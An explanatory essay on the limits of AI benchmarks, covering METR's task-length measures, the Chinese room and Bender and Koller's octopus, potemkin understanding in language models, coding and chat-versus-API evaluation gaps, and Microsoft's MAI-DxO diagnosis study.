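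### Models that outgrow the tests

A ranking shows which model is better, but not by how much. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a huge gain in capability, or hardly any. Going from 0 to 1 per cent on a test of scientific breakthroughs would matter far more than going from 90 to 91 per cent on a spelling test.

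METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to fix this by measuring task length in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

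In the same report, METR warned that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, they can't show how much longer a task it could handle. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work, because people have to do them to find out how long they take. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require 4,050 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

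Human performance also stops being a useful yardstick once models match or beat it, as METR found they usually did on its coding and optimisation tasks. The longest horizons come from work that a program can check. METR found improvement on tasks that are hard to score as well, but the oracle problem applies to those tasks. A 27-hour horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it doesn't show which tasks the model would complete 99 times out of 100, which someone needs to know before leaving it unsupervised.

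New tasks can also change the unit of measurement. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR measured with both an older and a newer version of its test. If one model had twice the horizon of another on the old version, it had about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one. An analyst who joins results from both versions into a single curve may therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. Costa also found that METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his selection of evidence about AI progress. Because those 52 results come from one set of tasks, they are not independent confirmations.

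The progress is still clear, because an increase from one hour to 27 hours is far too large for a stretched scale to explain. But it is now uncertain how to express the abilities of the best models as a number.

### Whether any test could show understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a manual. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the manual's rules for matching and arranging the symbols, and sends back answers that look like a fluent speaker's, even though he doesn't understand any Chinese. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that Searle framed the argument so that it doesn't depend on the technology, which means it also applies to neural networks.

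Sifakis takes the Chinese room to show that no experiment can detect understanding. If he is right, a model could respond perfectly to every possible prompt and we still wouldn't know whether it understood anything. He objects to treating benchmark success as proof of understanding both because the training data don't account for meaning and because nobody can show that the benchmarks are free of bias. Better benchmarks could deal with the bias, but not with the first objection, which draws on the Chinese room argument.

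Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is often mentioned together with Searle, but tests can check its claim, because the system it imagines eventually fails in conversation, which Searle's room never does. They argue that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words with something outside language. In their story, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help.

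Models that write working programs and prove new theorems are fulfilling requests their training data didn't answer. In code and mathematics, this counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail at such requests. It counts less against the prediction for physical situations, such as their example of fending off a bear. Defenders of the argument can reply that many models no longer learn from form alone, since developers also train them on images and on whether their code runs. Bender and Koller did allow that a system might learn some meaning from such data. But this reply means the argument no longer applies to those models.

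The classic answer to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man in it doesn't. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) finds this too vague because it leaves unclear where the understanding is and how to measure it. The paper looks at the manual instead. A questioner can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. A finite manual can't list infinitely many sums, so it has to contain a method for adding.

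There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and no machine could store that many sums. Sifakis's finite table of answers would therefore work only in theory, and a system of realistic size that reliably adds pairs drawn at random must be calculating. A test combined with a limit on memory can thus rule out one explanation of how the system works. It would not persuade Searle that the system understands addition, since a pocket calculator can add too.

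Many decisions don't depend on whether a model really understands. A hospital whose chatbot answered every message perfectly would have no practical reason to ask whether it understood them. Real chatbots make mistakes, though. When people say that a model "doesn't really understand", they often mean that it will fail in some situation where a person who had passed the same test would succeed, and testers can look for such situations.

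### Tests designed for people

Sifakis argues in his 2026 article that a driving test of less than an hour on a few roads is enough for people only because examiners can assume that a human candidate has a mental model of the world, notices what other drivers intend, and can judge an unforeseen situation. An AI system that passes has shown only that it can drive acceptably under the test's conditions. He makes the same argument about medical examinations, which don't test for empathy or judgment because examiners assume doctors have them. Doctors are also legally responsible for their mistakes, but an examination score can't determine who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes.

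Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn a similar thought into mathematics. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*

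In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept gets all the questions in S right. Here is a small example with haiku, poems whose three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables:

| | States the 5-7-5 rule | Rejects a 5-8-5 poem | Rejects a 5-7-6 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | Right | Right | Right |
| Person who believes the rule is 5-8-5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Model that sometimes miscounts | Right | Right | Wrong |

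If those were the only two kinds of people, asking for the rule would be enough to tell them apart, but it wouldn't expose the model. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They show that a keystone for people is a valid test of models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h. It would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h, because a test that catches every human misunderstanding would then catch every model's too. Test designers could also study how models go wrong and build keystones specifically for models.

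To see how often the problem arises, the researchers asked seven models, all now superseded, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. They then had to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

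The reported "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. The first figure is double the models' actual error rate of about 27 per cent. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1.

In a second experiment, models wrote new questions about concepts from MMLU questions they had answered correctly, answered the new questions, and then graded answers that were meant to be right or slightly wrong. Their grades differed from the intended ones in about 31 per cent of cases, which gives a rate of 0.62 after the same doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes.

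These results show that a correct definition was weak evidence that those models could apply a concept. It is less clear whether it is strong evidence that people can. Many students can recite a definition they can't use, and the researchers relied on examples, not a human comparison group, to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors. They also tried requiring several correct applications as well as the definition, and found that this was only modestly better evidence of understanding. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, and a model with 90 per cent accuracy would do that only 35 per cent of the time.

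An exam that works for people supports a claim about a model only if someone has checked that the model makes mistakes similar to people's, or has tested the model directly on the uses that matter. This will still be true when the current scores are out of date.

### From ability to use

A model can have an ability and still be risky to rely on. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 separate programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middling entries from expert teams, and none matched the best of those entries.

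Two of the programs had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, which any statistician would notice at once. Another attempt had an average error of about 3 standard deviations, which is more worrying in practice because it is still far larger than most real effects but might not look absurd. All of these count the same in a score that records only right or wrong. The study covers a single task and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is better evidence about what accuracy scores leave out than about how often today's models fail.

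The software around a model can also differ between testing and use. Testers usually send prompts through an API, a connection for programs, whereas most people use a chat window that may also search the web. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the chat window, with and without search. The choice between API and chat changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points, but turning on search lowered it by up to eight. Three identical runs didn't all give the same answer on up to 21 per cent of the questions. The model also refused some questions in one setting and answered them in another. A company that tests only through the API without search therefore hasn't tested the product its customers use if they get a chat window with search.

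### A diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

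On these cases, the 47-point lead is very large. Even if each side had diagnosed only 50 of the hard cases, the margin of error would be about 17 points. Each case has a known diagnosis, so grading is easier than for a summary of a letter, although someone still has to decide whether "lymphoma" is close enough when the correct answer is a specific type of lymphoma.

To extend the result to similar cases, we have to assume that the model hadn't seen the answers. The journal prints its cases with their solutions, so the most convincing evidence would be equal success on cases published after the model's training ended. The journal's cases are also a poor sample of ordinary medicine, because editors choose unusual and instructive ones. But the system still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are a different and more typical kind of problem. That would be surprising if it had only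 memorised famous puzzles or learned to suspect rare diseases.

The study is good evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis by choosing questions and tests in a simulated case. Diagnosis in a clinic also involves patients who forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them, and a doctor there can notice that someone is struggling for breath before anyone asks. The study compared the system with generalists, but a hospital would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. A doctor who used the system might also do better or worse than either the doctor or the system alone.

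Sifakis wrote in 2026 that technology companies' claims to beat experts at diagnosis don't establish general intelligence or trustworthiness. He added that the results may be sound and that the problem is what people conclude from them. That is fair to this study, but a hospital needs to know what happens in the 17 per cent of hard cases and the 20 per cent of emergency cases that MAI-DxO gets wrong, whether or not the system understands medicine. Missing a treatable cancer is much worse than naming the wrong virus when the treatment is the same, but an accuracy figure counts each as one error.

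Physicians made more mistakes than the system on the same cases, so not using it could also harm patients. The results are strong enough to justify a trial in which doctors see the system's suggestions for some patients but not others, and researchers compare the patients' outcomes. They don't yet justify letting the system diagnose patients alone.
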